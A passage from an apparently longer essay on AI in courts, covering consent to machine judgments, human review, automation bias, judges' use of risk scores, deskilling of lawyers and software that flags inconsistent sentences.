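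Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, would let a machine decide a case only with the parties' "freely and fully informed consent". In a lecture in Sydney in August 2026, he predicted that many people would choose a decision "in minutes by a machine at little or no cost" over waiting months or years for a judge. He suggested starting with calculations, such as personal injury damages or the value of shares. Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026) also reports his claim that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90 percent of them without human intervention.

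In November 2026, Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, suggested two ways to use AI in deciding cases (Hilborne, 2026, *Sales*). First, the parties to some kinds of dispute could agree to let AI decide. He pointed out that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial, already lets people waive some of its protections if they do so voluntarily and know what they are giving up. Second, AI could make the first decision in fields such as planning and welfare, with a human court reviewing it. He named low-value civil disputes as another obvious area for experiments, but said serious criminal cases were "a very different matter".

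Consent answers most of the objections to machine judges, because a person who values a human hearing can keep it, but consent is harder to obtain than it looks. A customer may accept a machine judge by clicking on a shop's terms, much as John Smith in the experiment had to take his camera dispute to arbitration. A claimant who can have a machine today or a judge in two years has a choice, but a government that underfunds the courts has made the wait for a judge much worse. Both sides must also agree, and a debtor who benefits from delay will refuse, so a scheme based on consent may leave out many of the cases that cause the courts' backlog.

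Review by a human court doesn't need anyone's consent, and human-rights law already accepts that such review can sometimes make up for a first decision-maker's lack of independence. In *Bryan v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found that a planning inspector was not an independent tribunal, but it found no violation of Article 6 because the High Court could review his decision, even though it couldn't rehear all the evidence. The inspector, however, was a person who had held a hearing, and Solicitor News reports that Vos considers it unclear whether a machine's decision could satisfy Article 6.

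Review also reaches only those who ask for it. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 welfare claims and gets 500 of them wrong, all to the claimant's disadvantage. If 50 of those 500 claimants appeal and the court corrects 45 of the decisions, the other 455 stay wrong. The people who don't appeal may be ill, unable to read the letter, or convinced that a computer can't be wrong. A government could catch many more of these mistakes by sending a random sample of unfavourable decisions to the court without waiting for an appeal.

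### Automation bias

A human who has to approve every decision should catch more mistakes than an appeal court does if she checks the decisions herself, but people often don't. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, takes two forms. A reviewer may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow the machine's advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

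In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that warned them of important events. When the computer gave no warning, these students noticed 59 percent of the events, compared with 97 percent for students without a computer. When it gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the other instruments, which they knew were reliable, showed it was wrong. Judges have more training and more at stake than the students did, but they also have heavier workloads.

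Lord Sales warned that the human in the loop may gradually become a rubber stamp, and that this danger grows as AI becomes more reliable. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 200 drafts has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. Vos said workload would have a similar effect: if a judge receives 1,000 machine decisions, "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval". A judge who reviewed them all in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each.

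Careful review can also increase the number of errors. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the machine's mistakes but wrongly changes 2 percent of its correct decisions. The table shows the effect of her review on 10,000 decisions by an inaccurate machine and 10,000 by an accurate one.

| | Machine wrong in 10 percent of cases | Machine wrong in 1 percent of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 1,000 | 100 |
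| Mistakes she corrects | 500 | 50 |
| Correct decisions she spoils | 180 | 198 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 680 | 248 |

She improves the poor machine's results and more than doubles the good one's errors. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its mistakes she corrects and *w* the share of its correct decisions she spoils, review reduces the number of errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*.

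When the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, a human reviewer reduces the number of errors only if she is more than 9 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. When it is wrong 1 percent of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. But some errors are more serious than others. If she corrects 50 wrongful convictions and wrongly cancels 198 fines, most people would want her to continue.

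### What judges do with risk scores

The best field evidence on review comes from American judges who see risk scores, and these judges defer to the scores less than the cockpit experiment might suggest. *Man and machine* concludes that such tools have a "modest or nonexistent" effect on bail and sentencing decisions.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's practice of giving judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the scores rated as especially risky.

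The score predicts only who will reoffend. A judge may also think that a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old who did the same thing, so not all of that leniency is error. A machine judge that sentenced by risk alone would send more young people to prison, and a legislature would have to decide whether it wanted that.

In the Dane County trial, the judge overrode about a quarter of the scores, and seeing them did not make the judge more accurate. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2023), which analysed earlier data from the trial, found that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. There were signs that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky, so a small average effect can hide larger changes for particular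 groups.

Letting judges override a risk score can also bring back the partiality that the score was meant to remove. Kentucky made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Alex Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

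Reviewers can do well when they have information of their own. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that a technical fault had given some families the wrong score. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records.

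The officer in Modesto who checked red-light recordings had a similar advantage, because he could see for himself whether a lorry blocked the picture. Review seems to work best when the reviewer has a clear question, independent evidence and enough time.

A judge who receives an LLM's draft is in a weaker position than one who receives a risk score, because the draft already sets out the facts, the law and the sentence in confident prose, while a judge with a score must still work these out herself. In *Intelligence v Independence*, Rozenberg quotes a warning from Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior English judge, that an AI system may offer "an attractive formulation which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis". The findings on risk scores may therefore underestimate how readily judges will accept drafts.

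A court could ask the judge to write down her own provisional answer before she opens the draft, though this would lose some of the time the draft saves. It could also change what the machine shows her. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had 48 people make parole decisions unassisted, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation based on a definition of fairness. The explanations improved the fairness of their decisions, but the participants were recruited online and were not judges.

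In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He worries that requiring oversight makes officials comfortable with algorithms they should not use. He proposes that agencies should have to show that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

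Courts could test judges directly to estimate how many mistakes they catch in the drafts they review. Airport security software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to an X-ray of a harmless bag to see whether the screener notices. A court could likewise add drafts with known mistakes to a judge's pile, as long as it removed them before anyone issued them. The tests would also give judges a reason to keep looking for mistakes.

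### Keeping the ability to check

A reviewer also has to know enough law to recognise a mistake. Lord Sales fears that courts and law firms will stop producing people who can. Junior lawyers learn by reading 50 cases and finding out which ones matter, or by writing a note that a senior colleague then criticises in detail. A firm that gives this work to AI saves money this year but may have no experienced lawyers in ten years. Lord Sales said judges who stopped researching and writing would lose their critical faculties too. He thinks the greatest long-term danger is that people "gradually lose the ability to know" whether the machine is wrong (Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026)).

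Some evidence from medicine suggests that people's skills may fade when they rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22 percent afterwards. The decline appeared within months, but the study was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have caused it. Legal judgment may fade more slowly than the habit of scanning a screen, or its decline may be harder to notice.

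Sales proposes that some lawyers should do parts of their training without AI, and that firms and courts should invest heavily in a smaller group who can supervise the machines. This is sensible but expensive, and a firm that pays for the training may then lose the lawyer to a competitor. Courts are better placed to do this, since they need the skill themselves and can require judges to decide some cases without AI.

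If only 50 experts, trained at the same few institutions, check the machines' decisions for a whole country, they may also share blind spots, and a government that wanted to influence the courts would have fewer people to pressure. Some lawyers reject the whole idea. One reader of Legal Cheek's report replied that juniors will work with AI all their lives and need the same judgment to assess its output as for any other research tool. That may be so, but the reader doesn't explain how juniors would acquire that judgment.

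### Machines that check judges

The judge can also decide first and then have a machine check whether her decision is out of line with similar cases. Because she thinks the case through before seeing the machine's output, she avoids much of the danger of automation bias and keeps her skills. The defendant still gets a human hearing, and a particular person is still responsible for the decision.

This could reduce noise with little extra work. In the earlier example, judges' sentences for the same crime average 24 months with a standard deviation of 8. Suppose software flags every sentence more than 12 months from the average, and a second judge, who doesn't know the first sentence, decides those cases again. If the sentences follow a bell curve, the software flags about 13 percent of them, but these account for 52 percent of noise². Replacing them with the second judge's sentences reduces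 noise² from 64 to about 39. Having four judges decide every case would reduce it to 16 but take four times the work, while deciding the flagged cases again adds only about 13 percent.

The calculation assumes that the software can identify similar cases, which is the difficult part. As with the Harris County bail decisions, the database may not show how violent an assault was. The software would then flag a judge's long sentence for an especially violent assault because she had considered a fact missing from the database. Flagged sentences should therefore be reviewed, and never corrected automatically.

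A machine of this kind can detect inconsistent sentencing but not a bias that all judges share. If every judge in a country sentences rural defendants too harshly, each harsh sentence looks normal.

Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Fairness?*, describe Chinese courts that use software to warn when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. The effect of a warning depends heavily on who sees it. If it goes to a judge's superiors, she may move her sentences towards the average to avoid trouble, which gives the software considerable control over decisions that it officially only checks. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, argue that Chinese and common-law courts mean very different things by words such as "fairness" and "bias" when they apply them to their AI systems. A tool adopted to help judges in one country could be used to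 discipline them in another.

France went to the other extreme in 2019 by making it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse judges' names from published rulings to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide. The ban protects judges from harassment and from lawyers who shop for a favourable court, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to discover that two judges in the same court treat similar cases differently. A milder rule could send the flags privately to the judge and publish only totals for each court, while letting an appeal court see the flag in a case before it.

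Police forces could regularly compare tickets with records of drivers' speeds, as the Florida researchers did. A force could then question an officer whose tickets showed a large gap between minority and white drivers, and she could explain what was missing from the data. The comparison would need many tickets for each officer, so it would work for speeding but not for rare decisions such as whether to shoot.
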